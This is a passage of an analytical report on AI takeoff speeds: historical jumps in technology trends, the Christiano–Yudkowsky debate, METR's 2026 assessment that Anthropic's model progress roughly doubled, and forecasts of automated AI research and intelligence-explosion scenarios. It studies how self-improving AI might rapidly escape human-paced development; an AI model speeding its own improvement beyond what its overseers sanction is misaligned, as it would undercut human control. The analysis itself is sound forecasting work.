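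A year of progress is also a much bigger improvement in some fields than in others. A century on the old trend made explosives about 15% more powerful, while AI time horizons that doubled every seven months would grow more than a hundred-thousandfold in ten years. AI could therefore change the world without a jump by this method's definition, so a low base rate for jumps is weak evidence about whether it will.

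### Did the faster pace last?

For forecasting AI, changes in the growth rate are more relevant than single jumps. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow.

The aftermath varied a great deal:

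| Event | Size of jump | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | over 1,000 years | Four taller record pyramids within about a century, then nothing taller for nearly 4,000 years |
| Great Eastern | about 400 years | No larger ship for about forty years |
| First nuclear weapons | about 7,000 years | Power per kilogram rose a further thousandfold by 1960 |
| Ceramic superconductor of 1987 | 140 years | Rapid gains for a few years; later progress depends on the measure |

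AI Impacts puts the rise in the record temperature for superconductors after 1986 at 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times the old rate, but its series includes a later material that works only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record stood at about 133 kelvin for more than thirty years before researchers raised it by some 17 kelvin, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. That gain averages about half a kelvin a year, close to the pace before 1986, whereas thirty years at 5.7 kelvin a year would have taken the record past room temperature. On this measure, the discovery of the ceramics seems to have led to several years of rapid progress, after which the record rose at about its old pace from a higher starting point.

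Progress can also speed up without any single large jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of the trend across all the records. They came so close together that each was a modest step. If AI models are released frequently, an observer who looks only at the gap between one model and the next could miss an acceleration in the same way.

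### Growth modes of the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2000 that world output has grown in a series of exponential modes, each much faster than the one before. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The move to farming made growth about 280 times as fast, and the move to industry made it a further 60 times as fast. If another transition had an effect in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson regarded the pattern as weak evidence that a new mode could arrive within the next century.

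The evidence is weak because it contains only two transitions. Suppose the speed-up from each transition is a random draw from one unknown distribution. A third draw is then equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three, so it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between 60 and 280. Even this assumes, as Hanson does, that the next transition would belong with the other two. Output figures for most of history are also reconstructed from rough guesses about population and living standards. A smoothly accelerating curve can fit them too, as it did the warships, in which case there were no separate growth modes.

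Hanson's series still counts against the common assumption that growth of a few per cent a year is a permanent feature of economies. People may assume this because every living economist has seen little else, but such growth is recent and extraordinarily fast by long-run standards. Another change of pace is therefore conceivable, though the series gives no probability or date for one.

### Christiano against Yudkowsky

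Hanson argued against an abrupt AI takeoff, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as his successor on that side. Christiano expects AI to transform the world through growth that steepens without a sudden break. His central argument, from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself. So before anyone builds AI that could transform everything, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms a great deal.

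He turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so this "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with the alternative. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

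Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, expects a much more abrupt change and has often compared AI to a nuclear pile. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) points out that this analogy is about a single pile going from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material, not about the power of bombs. Each fission triggers less than one more on average until the pile passes a critical point, after which the reaction multiplies. Self-improving AI would have the same kind of threshold, so years of modest effects could precede a very rapid change.

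Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly disagree about what the world will look like before that change. Yudkowsky thought some developments were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a $10 trillion training run for a single model and a doubling of the world economy in four years. Christiano is also less certain than the labels imply, since he gave fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

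Most trends moved smoothly most of the time, and crowded, heavily funded fields leave few easy gains for one group to find alone. Both points favour Christiano. Yudkowsky's view gets support from nuclear weapons, which show that a new physical mechanism can make a long record irrelevant. Counting cases can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which cases resemble AI.

### The Olympiad bet

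In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on that would resolve soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which gifted school pupils attempt six hard problems over two days. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would perform at gold-medal level in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) records his probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%.

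A prediction market on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% shortly before the 2025 contest. That July, Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal performances. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) notes that both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. The market resolved to yes, and a comment under Christiano's post says he confirmed the outcome.

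Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano at first endorsed using these ratios as weights, then withdrew the suggestion because neither of them had thought about the question carefully.

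Even a factor of two overstates what the bet shows about takeoff. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Since he gave a gold an 8% chance overall, those figures imply a chance of about 13% if takeoff was going to be hard and 6% if it wasn't, so he would have thought a gold unlikely either way.

He also listed reasons not to read too much into the result. There was almost no earlier trend in AI performance at the Olympiad, so the bet couldn't test whether trends hold. Investment in theorem proving had been low, whereas his argument for continuous progress is about crowded fields with a lot of money at stake.

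The way AI reached gold supports that caution. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the difficulty of the 2025 problems was unusually lopsided. On the American team coach's difficulty scale, the five problems AI solved were rated 25 or below, and the one it didn't solve was rated 50. Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, including one rated 40, and a Google model had solved one rated 30 from an American contest in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the gold showed better reliability, with five complete proofs without logical gaps, but no clearly new ability.

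So the event that earned Yudkowsky his credit arrived in fairly small steps. Christiano had misjudged how soon it would come, and in a later comment on the market he put public progress in AI mathematics near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. But the bet was only about the date, and either a fast continuous trend or an abrupt break could produce an early gold. A bet on the size of the largest gain between successive systems, or on something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, would have been a better test. Christiano says they looked for such claims and found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

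### Base rates without a precedent

None of the technologies in AI Impacts' trends took over the research that improved it. The two AI trends in the collection, image recognition and chess, had no jump of more than ten years, but people did the research behind both. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* concludes that we can learn nothing from history about something so unprecedented. Another calls that a wild claim. The first commenter does go too far, but the historical rate affects a forecast less than one might expect.

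Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI behaves like past technologies, in which case the chance of a jump is 0.1% a year, and a 20% chance that automated research works as the more explosive models predict, in which case the chance is 10% a year. The combined probability of a jump is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1% a year. Doubling the historical rate raises this to only 2.2%, while doubling the weight on the explosive models raises it to 4.1%. The historical rate is a good reason to start with a low weight on those models, but nearly all of the remaining disagreement is about whether automated research would work as they predict.

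Past cases are more useful for showing how jumps happen. Aeroplanes improved gradually for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles. When one did in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles by watching rocket speeds rise faster than aircraft speeds and working out when rockets could fly far enough.

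Automated research could have a similar threshold, because in Tadepalli's model the tasks AI can't do hold back output until few of them are left. Most of the effect would then come late, after a long period in which AI took on more of the work but the overall pace changed much less. The share of research that still needs people would correspond to an aeroplane's range, and a forecaster could track it while the headline trend still looked normal.

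## Has AI progress already sped up, and is AI the cause?

To measure a speed-up, an analyst has to decide when the old pace ended and the new one began. The usual method lets the data choose the date by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break:

score before the break = a + b × t

score after the break = a + b × t + c × (t − τ)

Here t is the date, τ is the date of the break, b is the old pace and b + c is the new one. A program tries every possible τ and keeps the one with the smallest errors. The progress multiplier is (b + c) / b. If b is 15 points a year and c is 13.5, the multiplier is 1.9.

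Two lines fit any data at least as well as one, so a better fit isn't enough to show a break. Analysts also try many possible break dates, and one of them will often make random scatter look like a change of pace. A break is convincing only if it improves the fit by more than chance would and still appears when the analyst adds or drops a few AI models.

### The break of 2024

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score to date rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's page of comments, places the speedup in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Too few models set records each year to date the change much more precisely. AI could do little AI research at either date, so the pace of progress on this index had already nearly doubled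 without much help from AI.

METR's time horizons also grow faster in recent data. These are its January 2026 estimates, with the yearly growth that each one implies:

| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If horizons had grown at a constant exponential rate, the estimated doubling time would be about the same whichever year the fit started from. Instead, it falls steadily with later starting years. This is good evidence of a speed-up, but its size is uncertain because the later fits use fewer models. A forum post on the same update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts current growth at about tenfold a year.

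That post also predicts that the pace will drop back in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. While reinforcement learning is a small part of a company's computing budget, the company can multiply its spending on it many times over. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only as fast as the budget does. This kind of speed-up would be real but temporary, and it wouldn't require help from AI.

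### How much data does it take to see a doubling?

Suppose a score usually rises 15 points a year, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the pace has just doubled to 30. Measured gains vary around the true gain with a standard deviation of 3 points. Six months later, the score has risen by 12.

The old pace predicts a gain of 7.5, so the result is 4.5 points above it. The doubled pace predicts 15, so the result is 3 points below it. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the evidence favours the doubled pace by this ratio:

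exp(−½ × (3/3)²) ÷ exp(−½ × (4.5/3)²) = 0.607 ÷ 0.325 = 1.87

The forecaster started with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.87 gives odds of 0.47, so a gain 60% above trend raised the forecaster's probability only from 20% to 32%.

If the gain over a full year is 27 points, it is 12 points above the old pace's prediction and 3 below the doubled pace's. The ratio is then about 1,800, and the probability rises to 99.8%. The gap between the two predictions has grown from 7.5 points to 15, while the noise has stayed the same.

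This near-certainty depends on two assumptions. The first is that the standard deviation is 3 points. If it is 6, the same gain of 27 points raises the probability of a doubled pace only to 62%. The second is that the pace either doubled or stayed the same. Suppose the forecaster had also given a 5% chance to a single jump of 12 points with no change in the pace afterwards, taking that 5% from the probability of an unchanged pace. The expected gain with a jump is exactly 27 points, so the probability of a doubled pace falls to about 71%. Only later models could distinguish a jump from a doubled pace, because the expected gain in the second year is 15 points after a jump and 30 at a doubled pace.

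### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence of a more recent break comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and held about fifteen interviews there.

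According to METR's list, which thezvi quotes, the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, and records of how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models. It also saw headcounts, the company's spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents on what AI had contributed on its own. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met with the team often. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

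METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic chose what to remove. Bot Mutiny says Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up competitors, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

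METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. None of this suggests that METR's figures are wrong.

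METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project share this view.

### Why the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9

The public case for a doubling relies mainly on the AECI. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic builds the AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model can be scored without taking every test. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

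METR's multiplier of 1.9 for AECI scores since October 2025 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. That interval comfortably excludes an unchanged pace, but it covers only the scatter of scores around lines drawn with one method. Changing the method moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, so at least one defensible analysis finds almost no change. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 allows for both kinds of uncertainty and is probably the best single range to use.

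METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers and got a multiplier of 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the baseline too slow and 1.9 an overestimate of the speed-up. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. A simpler reason to expect a lower figure is that the 2024 break raised the pace of the industry's best scores well before October 2025, so a baseline that includes every developer was already fast.

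METR lists further reasons it could be wrong. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AECI gains have sometimes understated gains in real use.

### Why public models looked close to trend

Including unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that little has changed. It also raised the estimated multiplier from 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. That argument was reasonable when based only on released models, whose scores, according to thezvi, could show a step up with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before.

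A few models can matter this much because the newest scores are at the end of a short line, where each one has the greatest effect on the slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways to see which models mattered. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace of about 29 points a year. A later one, Model 4, scored so well that dprkay assumes it belongs to the Mythos family.

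In dprkay's interpretation, scores jumped substantially with Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. This fits the data well and gives a smaller lasting speed-up than METR's 1.9. Some speed-up remains, though, because a jump alone cannot explain why later models' scores kept rising so quickly.

Whether a new model appears to show faster progress also depends on which models it is compared with. Todd wrote in the spring that Mythos looked about on trend on Epoch's index but showed six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. A commenter pointed out that both claims came from the same Anthropic scores, which someone had converted to Epoch's scale. The claims differed mostly because they used different trends for comparison. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but not of the best models across the industry.

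A company that is behind can double its pace without changing the industry's trend until it catches up. Suppose the industry's top score rises by 15 points a year, and a company 8 points behind starts gaining 30 a year. The company needs more than six months to catch up, and until then the top score keeps rising at the same rate. nostalgebraist finds this pattern in the public ECI. Anthropic's own best scores began rising faster in late 2025, even with unreleased models excluded, and the company then caught up with OpenAI. The industry's trend had been roughly straight since its break in 2024.

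### Anthropic's estimates during 2026

Anthropic published several figures of its own before METR's assessment, and they don't all measure the same thing:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Spring, with Mythos Preview | Staff four times as productive, implying less than a doubling of progress |
| August risk report, public version | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August risk report, private version | Central estimate just under 2 |
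| System card for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 |

The last three rows are not evidence of a rising trend. The first is a minimum, and METR's figure is higher than the one before it because METR included newer models. The company's private view had also been close to METR's. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private August report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

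METR had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR found the survey's sample too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based this on its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field, rather than on the report. Together, the two reviews suggest that METR is neither hostile to Anthropic nor captured by it.

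The difference between "just under 2" and "2" matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a test for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test's two conditions. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

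Cotra is probably right if "or expect" has its usual meaning, because a company at 1.9 and accelerating should expect to reach 2. The observed figure alone is too close to 2 to settle the question. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy.

OpenAI's threshold is based on how much a model helps with labour. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework classifies a model as High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model could meet this threshold while the company's overall pace rose much less than twofold, so a High rating at OpenAI would not be equivalent to crossing Anthropic's threshold.

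### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

METR is confident that computing power cannot explain why progress sped up, because the amount Anthropic uses for training has kept growing but no faster than before. This counts against an explanation Todd favoured in the spring, that an unusually large training run might have produced Mythos's scores. The remaining explanations are AI assistance, better ideas, more staff, better data and new training methods. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for choosing AI assistance among these.

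Measures of how much work AI does inside a company can support the claim that AI is speeding up AI development, but they can't settle it. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic concedes that such public tests can't show whether AI is speeding up AI development, so it turns to internal evidence.

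But the internal measures mostly count activity, and a rising share of AI-written code may partly reflect people writing more code because it has become easier. Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in August is more relevant because it covers whole pieces of work. It still doesn't measure speed directly, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

METR found that AI helps mainly as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports that METR judged AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

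The staff surveys give the most dramatic numbers but are the weakest evidence. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in October came from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, which people answered with little effort, according to Infobae. The Indian Express says the gain was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In an earlier survey, one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that further discussion would lower the numbers.

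Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people took to answer, both of which matter a great deal. Asking "How much longer would today's work have taken without AI?" tends to produce a high answer, because people take on tasks that they would never have attempted without it. Someone who writes ten small tools in a day with AI might need two weeks to write them by hand, but without AI they would have written only the most useful one.

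### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra instead assumes that AI has doubled the pace of progress and works out how much faster it must be making researchers. She gets about ten times, and each step in her calculation needs an assumption.

Cotra starts with effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Only software efficiency has sped up, so it has to supply all of the extra growth. Suppose software normally supplies a fraction f of the growth in effective compute. To double total growth, its contribution must rise from f to 1 + f, so software must improve (1 + f) / f times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if f is one half and 2.5 times if f is two thirds. She estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This calculation assumes that capability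 depends on effective compute in the same way as before.

Next she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better software. Computing power for experiments has not sped up, so the whole speed-up must come from labour. With equal weights, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. This range is sensitive to the weights, falling to about 3 to 5 if labour counts for two thirds and rising to 8 to 27 if it counts for one third.

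The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. After months of faster progress, Anthropic has used up more of the easy improvements, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to roughly 10, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

The growth equation suggests that this increase may be too small. If software normally improves threefold a year but has improved 2.5 times as fast for six months, it is now about 2.3 times as advanced as it would otherwise be. At the start, the faster pace required 2.5², or about 6, times as much labour as the normal pace. After six months, it requires about 14 times as much if β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is 0.5, and about 33 times as much if β is 1. The calculation assumes that the extra labour comes from faster researchers, who don't duplicate each other's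 work as extra people would.

Cotra uses "ten times" in this demanding sense, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, no matter how many.

Her result is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls, which she calls a surprisingly good match. The match deserves little weight, because other reasonable choices give anything from 3 to more than 30. One objection to METR's finding is that AI could have doubled the pace only if researchers were implausibly faster. If anything, the match removes that objection, because Anthropic's staff at least believe they are that much faster.

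### Was AI strong enough when the pace changed?

The same arithmetic works in reverse, as a test of whether AI can have caused the speed-up. Take any estimate of labour uplift, use its square root as the increase in the pace of software, and let software supply half of all progress. This leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the results are somewhat generous to AI:

| Estimate of labour uplift | Uplift | Pace of software | Overall pace |
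|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spring 2026 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic staff with Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff with Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff with Mythos 5, mid-2026 | about 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff with the best internal model, October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

AI could have doubled the pace by October if the staff estimates are right, but it can't have done so in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Even in February, the pace implied by the staff's median answer was only 1.2 times the old one. Todd reports a lower figure from Greenblatt, which leaves more of the speedup unexplained by AI. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part at first.

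nostalgebraist proposes such a cause. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and nobody attributed that to coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's scores did the same a year later. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and was on a roughly straight line before and after. So the break at Anthropic may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later than it did at OpenAI.

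This explanation fits the timing better than AI assistance does, and it also fits the lower multiplier for all developers, whose baseline already included OpenAI's speed-up. But it concerns the start of the faster trend, while METR's 80% concerns the pace in October. Both can be right if the gains from reinforcement learning shrank just as AI's contribution grew, keeping the total about the same. This is possible, since *METR Time Horizons* forecast that those gains would shrink at around this time. It would still be a coincidence if one cause replaced the other without visibly changing the trend in scores.

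METR saw far better evidence on this point than anyone else outside Anthropic, which is a good reason to think that AI now contributes a substantial part of the speed-up. The 80% figure is much less certain, because the published scores would look about the same if the true share were half that. The two explanations imply different scores for the next few models. If reinforcement learning caused the break, scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year or slow down as its share of computing power stops growing. If AI is the main cause and staff have become six times as productive since February, the pace should already be rising above 29 points a year.

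## How do forecasters turn the evidence into probabilities and dates?

To predict a date without waiting for more scores, forecasters have to assume something about how AI's help with research will grow. Forecasters who build simulations write that assumption as an equation. People who answer surveys and interviews make it in their heads, so it is harder to check, but they can allow for changes that nobody knows how to model.

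### Simulating the path to automated research

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It is known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025. In that scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027 that leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by early 2028. The group also maintains a simulation, the AI Futures Model, which forecasts several milestones:

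- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model requires an estimate of the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. This estimate was originally based on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. Lifland and his colleagues therefore added two other methods in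 August, based on coding uplift and revenue.

Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of this method subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of the remainder every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

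The result is sensitive to these inputs. Here are the dates when one of them changes and the others stay the same:

| Changed input | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Remainder doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The 4 is the average from Anthropic's staff survey in the spring, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study. The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore doubled about every two months, which the AI Futures Project lengthens to 3.5 because the second survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's trend. Staff probably overestimate their uplift, but this wouldn't affect the doubling time if they exaggerated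 equally in both surveys. A bigger problem is that the 1.25 is a median for people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey.

The revenue method relies on the observation that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, then calculate when the ECI would reach the matching level. The method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as a company using more of its computing power to serve customers.

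All three methods give similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and all three methods use the same projection of effective compute. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs.

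Once the simulation reaches an Automated Coder, AI gradually takes over research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, and AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Each run draws its inputs at random, so progress explodes in some runs and accelerates only slowly in others. The model can therefore represent a regime change of the kind its equations describe. In the August version, software improvements take effect only after a new training run. This delay, which is similar to Ord's generation time, made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

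The forecasters then adjust the output by hand for what the equations leave out. Brendan Halstead's runs of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he also set a minimum gap of six months between an Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his runs. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. Kokotajlo moved his a month earlier.

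Before November, these forecasts had moved by months or a year at a time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its time horizons. The August update moved the group's dates only slightly. It also clarified that the group assumes development goes as fast as technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it should expect later dates.

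### Asking for a probability instead of a date

Survey respondents can estimate the probability that AI progress will accelerate without using an equation, as long as the question defines exactly what would count. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events in general.

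They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which means the pace would have to triple for two years. The growth between two models is measured by how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the later model with the algorithms of the earlier model's time, given about three months to adapt them. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether two models match, mainly by their economic value.

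The median was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought growth in computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, and improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to accelerate.

Very different futures would count as a yes. The pace could triple at the start of 2027 and stay there, or it could stay at its old level until mid-2028 and then rise to nine times that level for six months, which also adds up to six years of progress (1.5 + 4.5). Forecasters only have to judge whether progress would be fast enough, not how it would speed up. A lasting doubling of the pace, like the one METR later estimated for Anthropic, would count as a no.

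Participants also gave forecasts conditional on several possible developments. Assuming AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the median forecast was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. METR concludes that learning whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement among participants. Results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would resolve little of it, because many participants already expected AI to beat people on those tasks by 2027.

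The experts' answer is odd, though, because someone whose probability rises only from 20% to 20.5% must either be almost certain that the condition will be met or think that progress is nearly as likely to triple without it. In the first case, the person expects AI to do a month's research on its own and still doubts that progress will triple. Medians from eight people are not enough to tell which of these they believed, or whether the two medians came from different people's answers.

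The groups diverged again under a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The AI experts then thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups also disagreed about the effects of a tripling. The AI experts gave a median probability above 18% to each of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. AI experts generally took a tripled pace to mean AI that matches people in all areas, whereas superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention.

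METR calls these results only suggestive. Participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed a median substantially. Still, the pilot showed that people can disagree separately about whether AI will be able to do the research, whether progress will then accelerate, and whether the rest of the world will change as a result.

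### What AI researchers expect, and why

Interviews are better for finding out people's reasons. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including eleven current or former researchers at frontier AI companies and nine academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of the research. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and when.

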